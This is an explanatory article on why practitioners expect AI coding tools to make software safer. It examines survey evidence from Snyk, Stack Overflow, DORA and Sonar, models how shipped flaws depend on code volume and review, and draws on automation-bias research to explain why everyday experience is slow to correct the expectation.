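# Why practitioners expect AI adoption to reduce risk, and how that expectation gets corrected

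## What it means to expect less risk from AI

Software security is the work of stopping attackers from making a program do things its owner did not allow, and much of that work is finding and removing mistakes in code. Until the early 2020s, people wrote nearly all code by hand. AI tools have since written a growing share, and many developers and managers have assumed that this makes software safer by default. In a 2023 survey by the security company Snyk, most respondents rated AI-written code as more secure than human code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes the same belief among developers and calls it contrary to the evidence. "AI reduces risk" can mean at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another, so whether the belief is right depends on which claim a person means.

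### Flaws, catalogues and tools

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow. SQL injection is a standard example. A website takes the name a visitor types into a form and pastes it straight into a database command. A visitor who types database code instead of a name can then read or delete other people's records. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers weak procedures and internal controls, so an organisation can be vulnerable even if its code is sound.

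Security specialists keep two public catalogues with similar names. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, such as SQL injection. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register lists individual flaws in particular products, with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. A single CWE type can be the root cause of many CVE records, according to CWE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The CVE register mostly leaves out software that a company writes only for itself, so researchers who study such software count CWE types instead.

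The OWASP Top 10, published by the non-profit security community OWASP, is a widely used list of the most serious kinds of web application risk. It groups CWE types into broader categories. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks broken access control, which lets users reach data or functions that the owner meant to keep from them, first and injection fifth. OWASP used test results from more than 2.8 million applications, but it had practitioners choose two of the ten categories through a survey, because test results cover only what testers already know how to detect.

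Many of those tests use *static analysis*, which automatically checks source code for likely flaws without running it. Static analysis is fast and inexpensive, but according to CWE it can find problems only in a program's code, not in its design. It can also miss many flaws in the code itself. In an extreme case from *Broken by Default* (2026), the static analysis tool CodeQL flagged none of 90 pieces of AI-written code in which a logic solver had proved a vulnerability.

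A *coding assistant* suggests or writes code, which a person then accepts, edits or rejects. GitHub Copilot, an early example, shows its suggestion as ghost text at the developer's cursor (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*). A *coding agent* plans, edits files and runs commands over many steps with limited human input. The difference matters for security because a person decides what to do with each of an assistant's suggestions, while a developer who supervises an agent may read only the finished change, or only its test results.

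### Four claims in one expectation

Each of the four claims calls for a different comparison.

| Claim | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| AI writes code with fewer flaws than people do | AI-written and human-written code for the same tasks |
| A person using AI produces more secure work | People with and without the tool, on the same tasks |
| AI finds flaws that people miss | AI review and human review of the same code |
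| Adopting AI lowers an organisation's total risk | Expected harm to the organisation with and without adoption |

To show that AI writes code with fewer flaws than people do, a researcher needs a *human baseline*: the rate of flaws in comparable code written without AI. Most security benchmarks lack one, according to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026). They report a *security pass rate*, the share of test tasks in which the generated code lacks the flaw in question, or the corresponding failure rate. In *SecReason* (2026), for instance, between 13.2% and 35.6% of the programs that worked correctly on one benchmark failed at least one security test. This shows that working code can be unsafe, but not whether people would have done better. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) applied static analysis to 7,117 GitHub files attributed to AI tools and found at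 least one CWE type in 12.1% of them. Without a scan of comparable human-written files, a reader can't tell whether that rate is higher or lower than the human one.

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) does include a human baseline. In Python, 5.55% of the human samples were vulnerable, and AI models exceeded that rate. The models are old, so the gap may not hold for current ones. The difference in the types of flaws may last longer. The AI-written Python contained far more command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine, while the human code more often failed to check for unusual conditions. A reviewer who has learned from human mistakes may therefore look for the wrong flaws in AI code.

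Whether a person *using* AI produces more secure work is a separate question, because the person chooses what to ask for, what to keep and what to look up. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 33 people an assistant built on OpenAI's early Codex model and had 14 others work without one. The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks, although the pooled effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). On average, that group also rated its answers as more secure than the other group rated theirs. One task was to open a file only if it lay inside a permitted folder. Participants who solved it securely tended to know already, or to find on the web, that they first had to resolve the file's path to its true location. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the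 assistant may have searched the web less. So a tool that writes better code than its typical user could still make the user's work worse, if it replaces a source that would have given the right answer. People can also turn poor suggestions into sound work, since 87% of the secure answers in the experiment had needed significant edits by the participants.

AI models can also be good at finding security flaws and still write flawed code. *Broken by Default* asked models to review the security of 89 pieces of provably vulnerable code they had generated, and they correctly identified 70 as vulnerable. Because every piece was vulnerable, the experiment doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag sound code. *SPLASH* (2026) offers the explanation that a capable model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it while generating code, only when separately instructed to review the finished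 program.

An AI reviewer that finds bugs people missed may still miss bugs that people would find. In the Stack Overflow podcast episode *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era* (2026), Tanya Janca, a lead author of the OWASP Top 10, discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found a decades-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. She attributed this partly to the model looking at code from a different perspective than a human does. She then recalled that when she worked at Elections Canada, her team paid for a code review and a simulated attack, fixed every problem, and paid for a second code review, and the new reviewer still "found a ton of stuff". Any fresh reviewer, human or AI, tends to find something new, which supports adding AI to the existing reviewers much more than it supports replacing them.

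The claim about an organisation's total risk is the broadest, and it is the one a manager usually has to decide on. ND-ISAC, which shares threat information within the US defence industry, quotes NIST's definition of risk as a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is to occur. Besides code quality, both depend on factors such as how much software the organisation releases and what that software protects. Direct evidence is scarce. Janca wants organisations' reports on their own security incidents, which could show whether a developer, an AI assistant or a third-party component introduced a flaw, but few organisations share such reports and many never write them. Her team added a warning about "vibe coding", in which people let AI write code and barely read it, as an extra item outside the ranked ten, but admitted that its data set contained nothing on the subject.

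### Counting the flaws that reach users

A simple formula connects the quality of code with the risk to an organisation:

**flaws shipped = changes made × share with a flaw × share that review misses**

Here, a change means one set of edits to a program, and review means any check before release, whether by people or by software. The example below uses invented numbers for a company that adopts AI tools and, with them, produces cleaner code and much more of it, while its reviewers fall behind.

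| | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Share with a flaw | 4% | 3% |
| Flawed changes | 40 | 75 |
| Share of flaws that review catches | 50% | 30% |
| Share of flaws that review misses | 50% | 70% |
| Flaws shipped | 20 | 52.5 |

AI writes code with fewer flaws in this company, but more than two and a half times as many flaws reach users. The drop in the flaw rate from 4% to 3% would, on its own, have reduced the number of shipped flaws from 20 to 15. The larger volume of changes raises that number to 37.5, and weaker review raises it to 52.5. A manager who tracked flaws shipped per change would hardly notice, since the figure rises only from 2.0 to 2.1 per hundred changes.

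Adoption does no harm if the company ships no more than 20 flaws, the same number as before. With 2,500 changes and review missing 70% of flaws, the flaw rate would have to fall to 20 ÷ (2,500 × 0.7), or about 1.1%. If review still caught half, the rate would have to fall to 20 ÷ (2,500 × 0.5), or 1.6%. In either case, having fewer flaws than human code is not enough, because the flaw rate would have to be well under half the human rate just to offset the extra volume.

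Adopting AI can also reduce the number of flaws shipped. Suppose the company also uses AI to check code, and the share of flaws caught rises to 80%. It then ships 2,500 × 3% × 20%, or 15 flaws, fewer than before adoption. Even if AI wrote worse code than people did, with 5% of changes flawed, a review that caught 85% of the flaws would leave 18.75. An organisation can therefore ship fewer flaws with a tool that writes worse code than its staff, provided that checking improves enough.

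The formula counts the flaws that new changes add but leaves out the old flaws that AI helps to find and remove. It also treats all flaws as equal, though fifty minor ones may well be preferable to one that exposes a customer database. OWASP, for example, classes cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers, as frequent with low impact, and SQL injection as rare with high impact.

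Speed of repair matters because a flaw is dangerous only while it stays open. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company used to take 90 days to repair a flaw after release and with AI takes 30. Its 20 flaws used to create 1,800 days of exposure in total. The 52.5 flaws after adoption create 1,575, so total exposure falls slightly even though the number of flaws has more than doubled. This faster repair doesn't help if attackers strike in the first week, because the flaws are still open then.

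### Trust and reliance

A mistaken belief about a tool does damage when someone acts on it, and researchers distinguish the belief from the action. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people use automated systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *Overtrust* is believing a tool to be more reliable than it is, and *overreliance* is acting on its output without as much checking as the tool's reliability calls for. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code containing vulnerabilities, deferring to the system despite knowing enough to act differently. Researchers often attribute such behaviour to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it.

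How much risk people expect from an AI system doesn't always determine how much they rely on it. A developer may think an assistant's code nearly perfect and still put it through a full security review because the employer requires one. A colleague may think poorly of the same assistant and accept its code unread because the release is due that evening. Raees and Papangelis (2026) likewise note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have to rely on a system they trust little. Changing the colleague's opinion of the assistant would do little good, since the deadline is the problem.

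*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable a tool is for the task at hand. People can trust a tool too much or too little, and Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. In software, a team that *distrusts* a good AI reviewer and ignores its warnings raises the share of flaws that review misses, just as a team that accepts code unread does.

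The phrase "for the task at hand" is an important part of the definition. Lee and See use the term *functional specificity* for the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. A manager's trust has low functional specificity if the manager hears that an AI model found a decades-old bug in an operating system and concludes that the model's own code needs less review. That trust may be well founded for finding flaws but not for writing code.

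Asking developers how secure they think AI-written code is can reveal overtrust only if someone has also tested the code. Raees and Papangelis argue that to detect overreliance, researchers have to observe case by case whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

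## What developers and security staff say they believe

Most evidence on how many practitioners expect AI to make software safer comes from surveys. Few researchers have asked directly about security. Others have asked about related topics, such as the accuracy of AI output or its effect on code quality, and the answers vary a good deal depending on the question.

### A large majority in 2023

The best-known figure comes from Snyk's *AI Code, Security, and Trust* (November 2023). Of 537 respondents in technology roles in the US, the UK and Canada, 75.8% said AI code is more secure than human code. This figure reflects the views of managers at least as much as those of people who write code. Respondents could choose more than one job title, and the most common was developer management (42.1%), followed by developer (37.6%). About three in ten chose IT management or security management.

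Snyk printed the wording and the full spread of answers for many of its questions, but not for this one, so we don't know what options respondents had. If they could choose only "AI" or "human", some might have preferred to answer "about the same".

According to Snyk, 91.6% of the same respondents said that AI tools suggest insecure code at least some of the time, and 56.4% commonly encountered security issues in the suggestions. The second figure is less reliable because the printed question was about "issues due to code suggested by an AI tool", without the word "security". A respondent who had seen only crashes and wrong results could also have answered "frequently".

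These answers are compatible, although Snyk treats them as contradictory. A manager who thinks that AI gets five changes in a hundred wrong, and that the staff get ten wrong, can say both that AI code is more secure and that AI tools suggest insecure code. If everyone answered both questions, at least 67.4% of respondents must have said both, because 75.8% and 91.6% add up to 167.4%.

A person can believe that AI code has fewer flaws than human code and still worry about the organisation's total risk, for instance because the team now releases far more code than it can review. This may explain why 87% of respondents to Snyk's survey were somewhat or very concerned about the security implications of AI coding tools, which Snyk attributes to "cognitive dissonance".

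Snyk sells software that scans code for vulnerabilities, so it has a reason to show that people are overconfident and that AI code is unsafe. Its report recommends automated scanning and quotes a customer praising its scanner. Press coverage made some of the results sound worse. SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals overreliance on AI coding tools among developers despite security concerns* (2023) put the share of teams with automated security checks below 10%, but Snyk had found that 9.7% of respondents worked in teams that automated at least three quarters of their security scans.

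### Novices and experienced developers

A university survey the following year produced very different results on a similar question. *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reports how confident 105 people were in the security of AI-generated code compared with code they wrote themselves. Only 25% were somewhat or very confident, including 1% who were very confident. Another 32% were neutral, and 43% lacked confidence, including 11% who had none.

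The researchers recruited respondents between May and July 2024 through their own contacts, LinkedIn, and conferences on software engineering and software security. People who attend security conferences probably worry about security more than most developers do. About half of the respondents were students, hobbyists, freelancers, and others who were not professional programmers.

Kudriavtseva and colleagues also had people rate their own ability to write secure code as beginner, intermediate or advanced, once without AI tools and once with them. Overall, 20% rated themselves higher with AI, 24% lower and 56% the same. The direction of the change depended on experience:

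| Experience | Rated themselves advanced without AI | Rated themselves advanced with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0% | 23% |
| 0 to 2 years | 0% | 8% |
| 3 to 5 years | 28% | 28% |
| 6 to 8 years | 56% | 44% |
| 9 to 11 years | 71% | 29% |
| More than 11 years | 70% | 10% |

Nobody in the most experienced group rated themselves a beginner without AI, but half did with it. That group's percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests that it had about ten members, so "half" may mean five people. The steady trend down the table is more persuasive than any single row, though the researchers didn't test it for statistical significance. They tested three other comparisons, and none met their threshold for significance.

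Kudriavtseva and colleagues suggest that the results may reflect the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject tend to overrate themselves because they can't see their own mistakes. But novices and experts could both be right about AI. If both accepted the suggestions of a tool that writes moderately secure code, the novice's work would become more secure and the expert's less so. It is also unclear what respondents meant by their ability "with AI". A developer with fifteen years' experience who chose "beginner" might have been rating the tool's code or their own inexperience at supervising it.

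The survey also shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers of a single group. When Kudriavtseva and colleagues asked about particular tools, without a comparison to respondents' own code, 46% of GitHub Copilot users and 34% of ChatGPT users were confident in the security of the code the tool generated. In the general comparison with their own code, 25% were confident.

Improved detection of vulnerabilities was named as a benefit of AI by 36% of respondents, while 52% named the introduction of new vulnerabilities as a risk. A majority (59%) thought that tools that create whole programs carry a higher risk of vulnerabilities than tools that complete code as a person types. Much of the industry has since moved towards coding agents, which are closer to the tools that most respondents considered riskier.

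### Trust in accuracy

The largest surveys come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 37,302 people answered a question about how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output in their development work. About 43% trusted it somewhat or highly, 30% distrusted it and 27% did neither. Prosus (2024), which owns Stack Overflow, reported that trust had risen by one percentage point since 2023.

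Trust then fell in 2025, though reports differ on how far. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives a fall from 40% to 29%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) quotes the same 29%, along with a more detailed breakdown from the same survey in which 33% trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it. A year later, Stack Overflow gave the 2025 figure as 31%. All three trust figures for 2025 are at least ten points below the 43% of 2024.

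Some of that fall may have come from a change in who answered. In 2024, 61.8% of the 60,907 people who answered a question about AI use said they currently used AI tools. That is about 37,600 people, almost exactly the number who answered the question on trust, so Stack Overflow seems to have asked only current users about trust. If the 2025 survey also asked people who avoid AI, trust would have dropped even if no user had changed their mind. In the extreme case, if 79% of respondents used AI, 43% of those users trusted it and no non-users did, overall trust would be 34%, close to the 33% in the detailed breakdown.

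Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) offers another explanation for part of the decline among people learning to code, namely that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option. This can't be right as stated, because 23% of learners had already chosen "neither trust nor distrust" in 2024.

Users had complaints that would explain a real loss of trust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 45% named AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, and 66% said they spent more time fixing such code. These complaints are about whether code works. A login page can work for honest visitors and still let an attacker in, so a developer who has lost faith in AI's accuracy may have no view on its security, and one who finds the code accurate may wrongly assume it is also safe.

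In 2026 the question changed. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked how much people trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their workflow, dropped the word "accuracy", and replaced the scale from high trust to high distrust with statements about when people trusted AI. The 14,304 answers divided as follows:

| Position on AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
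| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 2026 answers show that most developers attach conditions to their trust in AI, but not that trust has nearly tripled. Stack Overflow added up the four answers that contain some trust to get 87% and called this "a huge increase from 31% last year", but the two numbers measure different things. Someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could honestly say in 2026 that they trust it when they can easily verify the output, since that is how a distrustful person would use it.

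The most popular condition for trusting AI output, that it be easy to check, is a poor safeguard against vulnerabilities. Running a program is an easy way to verify that it does what its user wants. Verifying that nobody can misuse it is much harder, and even automatic scanners miss many flaws. A developer who relies on this condition may trust insecure code because it passed a test of whether it works.

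General favourability towards AI tools is somewhat easier to follow over time:

| Year | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72% | 6% |
| 2025 | 60% | 20% |
| 2026 | 62% | 22% |

Favourability was even higher in 2023, at 77%, according to Stack Overflow. The fall between 2024 and 2025 is uncertain for the same reason as the fall in trust, because about as many people answered the question in 2024 as used AI tools or planned to. Opinion barely moved between 2025 and 2026. However, the share who were very favourable rose from 24% in 2024 to 32% in 2026, so opinion has become more polarised.

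All these results come from volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. Developers who now ask a chatbot instead of using the site may be underrepresented, and they are presumably among those who trust AI most.

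### Trust and code quality at work

DORA, a Google Cloud research group that studies how organisations build and release software, found more favourable attitudes in 2025. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July. Asked how much they had trusted the quality of AI-generated output at work over the previous three months, 4% said a great deal, 20% a lot, 46% somewhat, 23% a little and 7% not at all.

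DORA counts the middle answer, "somewhat", as trust and so reports that 70% of respondents have some trust in AI output. If "somewhat" counted as neutral, as middle answers often do, the figure would be 24%. The executive summary also describes the remaining 30% as having little or no trust in "the code generated by AI". The question in DORA's *Survey Questions* doesn't mention code, and respondents also used AI for work such as proofreading, taking notes and making images. Someone who trusts AI to tidy up an email might have answered "a lot" while still checking its code closely.

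DORA's surveys show trust in AI output rising, the opposite of Stack Overflow's trend. The share of respondents with little or no trust fell from 39.2% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to TechTarget (2025), so the share who trusted AI output at least somewhat rose from about 61% to 70%. TechTarget instead gives the 2024 share with at least some trust as 87.9%, which would mean that trust fell. But 39.2% and 87.9% add up to more than 100%, so the two groups must overlap, probably because both include people who trusted AI "a little".

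Respondents were even more positive about code quality. When DORA asked how AI had affected the quality of their own code, 59% saw an improvement, 30% saw no effect and 10% saw a decline. More than half of those who saw an improvement called it slight. One developer told the researchers in an interview that AI often follows coding standards the developer might have forgotten or felt too lazy to apply.

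This question is closer to the claim that people produce better work with AI than to the claim that AI writes better code than people. It also doesn't define "quality", which developers use to mean that code is readable, consistent, fast or easy to change, as well as secure. Most respondents could therefore think a tool that makes code tidier improves its quality, even if it removes no vulnerabilities. DORA also estimated that people who had adopted AI more fully had less stable software releases, even though they reported better code.

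Google sells AI coding tools and Snyk sells security scanners, so their commercial interests are opposed. This does not prove that either company's numbers are wrong, but Snyk presented its respondents as dangerously trusting, while Google presented similar doubts as "healthy skepticism" and a sign of mature adoption.

Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, used a much stricter measure of trust. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly. This does not mean that nearly all developers distrust AI code, because "not fully" covers everyone from people who reject it outright to people who think it is right 99 times in 100. Few careful developers would claim full trust in a colleague's code, or in their own. According to Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026),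 the company found its more than 1,100 respondents partly through its own user forum, and people who already use a code-checking product may be warier than average.

### Whether opinion has reversed

Placed side by side, the results seem to show a collapse of confidence after 2023, followed by a partial recovery:

| Year of survey | Source | Respondents | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
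| 2023 | Snyk | 537, many of them managers | Security of AI code compared with human code | 75.8% called AI code more secure |
| 2024 | Kudriavtseva and colleagues | 105, about half not professional programmers | Security of AI code compared with one's own | 25% confident, 43% not |
| 2024 | Stack Overflow | 37,302, apparently all AI users | Accuracy of AI output | 43% trusted it, 30% did not |
| 2025 | Stack Overflow | More than 49,000 in the whole survey | Accuracy of AI output | 29% to 33% trusted it, 46% did not |
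| 2025 | DORA | Nearly 5,000 | Quality of AI output at work | 70% trusted it at least somewhat |
| 2025 | Sonar | Over 1,100 | Whether AI code works correctly | 96% did not fully trust it |
| 2026 | Stack Overflow | 14,304 | When to trust AI output | 87% trusted it under some conditions |

Only the first two rows are about security. Differences between the two surveys are a better explanation for the drop from 75.8% to 25% than a few months of experience with the tools, because the drop is so large. Snyk's sample leaned towards managers, who see less of the code. Respondents also compared AI code with human code in general in the first survey, but with their own code in the second. A developer who thinks they are more careful than most could believe that AI code is safer than the average person's but less safe than their own, and so would have counted as a believer in the first survey and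 a doubter in the second.

None of these surveys put the same security question to similar people in both 2023 and 2026, which would have been the clearest way to detect a reversal. The repeated questions covered accuracy, quality and general favourability, and between 2024 and 2025 trust fell in Stack Overflow's survey and rose in DORA's. Most practitioners may therefore still believe what Snyk's respondents said in 2023. The belief may also never have been as common as 75.8% suggests, since that figure comes from one survey with an unpublished question.

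Even two well-matched surveys would need to be compared carefully, because the tools have changed. Respondents in 2023 were mostly judging chatbots and tools that completed a few lines at a time, while many in 2026 were judging agents that write whole features. A developer with the same standards in both years could therefore give different answers.

The security company Aikido found that 96% of its respondents expect AI to write secure code eventually. Someone can expect this and still distrust the code AI writes today, but the expectation could affect current decisions. For instance, a manager who expects the next model to solve the problem might put off hiring a security reviewer.

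### What people do with code they doubt

Developers have increasingly used AI tools despite doubts about AI code. The share of Stack Overflow's survey respondents who used them rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, while reported trust fell from 2024 to 2025. In Sonar's survey, developers estimated that 42% of their code was AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from 6% in 2023, and expected the share to reach 65% by 2027.

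Developers can reasonably use a tool they doubt if they check its output. But Sonar found that only 48% of developers always check AI-assisted code before committing it, which means adding it to the project's shared record of changes. The other 52% sometimes don't, and no more than 4% of developers fully trusted AI code. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48% of developers had some doubt about AI code and still didn't always check it.

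That is the clearest evidence of a gap between what developers believe and what they do, but it may overstate or understate the gap. A developer who skips the check may know that a colleague and an automatic scanner will look at the code before release, or may skip it only for trivial changes. People also tend to describe themselves as more diligent than they are, so the true share who always check may be below 48%.

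Snyk avoided some of that self-flattery by asking respondents about other people. Nearly 80% said that developers in their organisation bypassed security policies at least some of the time to use AI tools, and 23% said that they did so all the time. Most respondents also said that their team had changed its security practices in response to AI, but the average organisation had made only about one change. The most common change, made at 18.4% of respondents' organisations, was to run security scans more often. However, managers were giving their impressions of what developers do, not reporting direct observations. Some of the bypassed policies may also have been bans on the tools themselves, and breaking a ban reveals little about how carefully developers check the code.

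Other figures may not show a real gap between belief and conduct. In DORA's survey, 30% had little or no trust in AI output, yet 95% of AI users relied on AI at least a little. But 35% of users relied on it only a little or not at all, a group that could include nearly all the sceptics. The answers on trust, reliance and frequency of use moved together so closely that DORA merged them into a single measure of AI adoption. People who trusted AI less also tended to use it less, as one would expect if belief guides conduct to some extent.

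Many doubters say they take extra care. In a survey by Kudriavtseva and colleagues, 61% of participants were more cautious about deploying AI-generated code than code written without AI, and 44% spent more time on security reviews of it, while 20% said they did not. When given a list of good habits, 82% recommended reviewing and understanding all AI-generated code before using it, but only 12 participants mentioned a thorough review when asked in an open question what they currently did. Open questions draw fewer mentions than checklists, so the gap between advice and practice is surely smaller than it appears.

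Companies also keep some checks that don't depend on an individual's diligence. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reported that AI agents had become some of the most popular tools for writing and testing code, but that manual checks still determined what reached production (the live systems that customers use). Developers also limit what they hand over to AI. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who developed with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well, where they are best placed to spot a mistake, and only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. This keeps the AI itself away from live systems, but the code it writes still ends up there, along with any vulnerability in its familiar-looking lines.

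## Why the expectation arises and why experience is slow to correct it

Developers who work with AI-generated code every day learn a lot about whether it works but very little about whether an attacker could misuse it. Research on other kinds of automation also suggests that people check a machine less as it proves reliable, even when they know it makes mistakes.

### What everyday use reveals

Suppose a developer asks an AI assistant for a page where customers can view their invoices. The page takes an invoice number from the web address, fetches that invoice and displays it. The developer logs in as a test customer, opens an invoice and sees the right figures. But the code never checks whether the invoice belongs to the customer asking for it, so anyone with an account can read other people's invoices by changing the number. The developer learned in a minute that the page worked, but the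 missing check may go unnoticed until a tester or an attacker tries another number.

In *The AI Security Report*, a late 2023 episode of the podcast The Secure Developer, Snyk founder Guy Podjarny said that "security is invisible" and that a missing check is especially hard to spot when glancing at code. Someone who only reads a suggestion can also skip thinking through how the code should work, which they would have to do if they wrote it themselves.

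A clean record therefore proves much less about security than about whether code works. Suppose a team ships 300 AI-written changes and no problem comes to light. The highest problem rate that is reasonably compatible with this record is roughly:

**highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ (number of changes × share of problems that come to light)**

At any higher rate, the team would have had less than one chance in twenty of a clean record. With invented detection rates, the formula gives:

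| Problem | Share that comes to light | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and wrong results, which users report | 95% | 1.1% |
| Vulnerabilities, if specialists test every change | 60% | 1.7% |
| Vulnerabilities, if the team waits for reports and attacks | 5% | 20% |

A team that learns of vulnerabilities only through attacks could have one in a fifth of its changes and still see nothing wrong. Its members would be right that the tool writes working code, and they might easily assume from the same experience that the code is secure.

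Developers seem to judge AI tools mainly by what they can see. In 2022, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, a small sample from a single large technology company, who commonly assessed a tool's ability by the time it saved or the lines of code it contributed. One trusted Copilot even though its suggestions might not run, because he could adjust them until they did. None of the measures the developers relied on provides much information about security.

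Lee and See distinguish trust based on a system's *performance* (what it does), *process* (how it does it) and *purpose* (why someone built it). People often infer one from another, so a developer who sees that a tool's code works may conclude that the tool has a careful process, and so trust the code to be secure. That inference is reasonable for a human colleague, because someone who takes care over one aspect of the work often takes care over others, but it is less reliable for AI models, which have often written working programs that failed security tests.

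### Appearance, comparison and reputation

AI-generated code usually has sensible names, consistent formatting and plenty of comments. When people write code, tidiness takes effort, so a tidy program is some evidence of a careful author. An AI model produces tidy code whether or not the logic is sound. A reviewer who still treats tidiness as a sign of care will overrate the code.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. According to Lee and See, people base trust partly on the category they think something belongs to. They trust an unfamiliar engineer, for example, because of the education and regulation behind the profession. People may trust professional-looking code in the same way, even when no trained professional has written or read it. A direct test would give reviewers the same flaw in a tidy program and an untidy one, and compare how often they caught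 it.

Podjarny offered another explanation for Snyk's finding that about three quarters of respondents called AI code more secure than human code. He wondered how many would have called it more secure than their own code, as opposed to "human code at large". That is a low bar, since it includes abandoned projects and beginners' exercises.

Podjarny was speculating, and Snyk didn't test his idea. A survey could test it by randomly giving each wording to half the respondents. If Podjarny is right, many of Snyk's respondents may have believed something true that was of little use to them. A company that adopts AI replaces or changes the work of its own developers, and whether that makes the company safer depends little on the average quality of the world's code.

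Lee and See report that people's initial trust draws on reputation and gossip, so vendors' safety claims can influence buyers before they have used a tool. One developer whom Wang and colleagues interviewed trusted Copilot more after reading that it was "bound by all these privacy laws". Privacy laws restrict what a company may do with personal data, but they don't make the code its product writes any harder to attack.

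A shortage of security staff could make such claims more attractive, since a manager who can't hire a specialist has a reason to hope that a tool will do the specialist's work. How much this hope affects anyone's estimate of risk is conjecture. Such a manager may also adopt an AI checker knowing that it is imperfect, having judged correctly that it is better than no check at all.

Podjarny attributed much of the enthusiasm to hype and the fear of missing out. Those motives can explain why people adopt AI tools, but a developer who fears being left behind may use a tool without believing it is safe.

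### Lessons from cockpits and control rooms

Engineers introduced automation into aircraft and factories partly to reduce human error, and researchers have studied the results for decades. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers of automated industrial plants who regard people as unreliable still leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. Operators must also monitor a machine that their employer installed because it does the job better than they do.

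Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to that role. Earlier experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. She added that operators stop monitoring a machine properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A developer who has approved two hundred sound changes in a row may likewise approve the next one without noticing what it does.

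She also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is out of hand. Coding agents can have a similar effect. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, describes a typical agent that runs tests on its code, feeds any errors back to the model and tries again. By the time a person sees the code, the agent has removed many of the visible mistakes that might have made a reviewer suspicious. But any vulnerability that the tests don't cover remains, even though the program passes them all.

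Bainbridge was also concerned that skills fade without practice. She reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. One developer interviewed by Wang and colleagues feared losing their "programming muscles" after accepting good suggestions for a while. If people learn to recognise vulnerabilities partly by writing code, long experience with AI could make them worse at noticing its mistakes, though for code this is still a conjecture.

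Bainbridge argues from other people's experiments, and parts of her argument apply poorly to software. A plant operator may have only minutes or seconds to react, while a code reviewer can spend an afternoon on one change, run the program again or ask a colleague. Her argument applies better when an agent produces more code than anyone has time to read.

#### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, measured how an automated aid changes what people notice. Eighty students performed simulated flying tasks and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

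The aid did not announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. Overlooking a problem because the machine failed to report it is called an *omission error*. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed this bad advice, which is called a *commission error*, 3.92 times on average.

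Yet the students got more right overall with the aid, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it. Anyone who looked only at the totals would have correctly concluded that the aid helped, but would have missed the new errors it caused. A company could likewise miss a new problem if AI reduced the total number of flaws in its code but made its developers worse at catching the rest.

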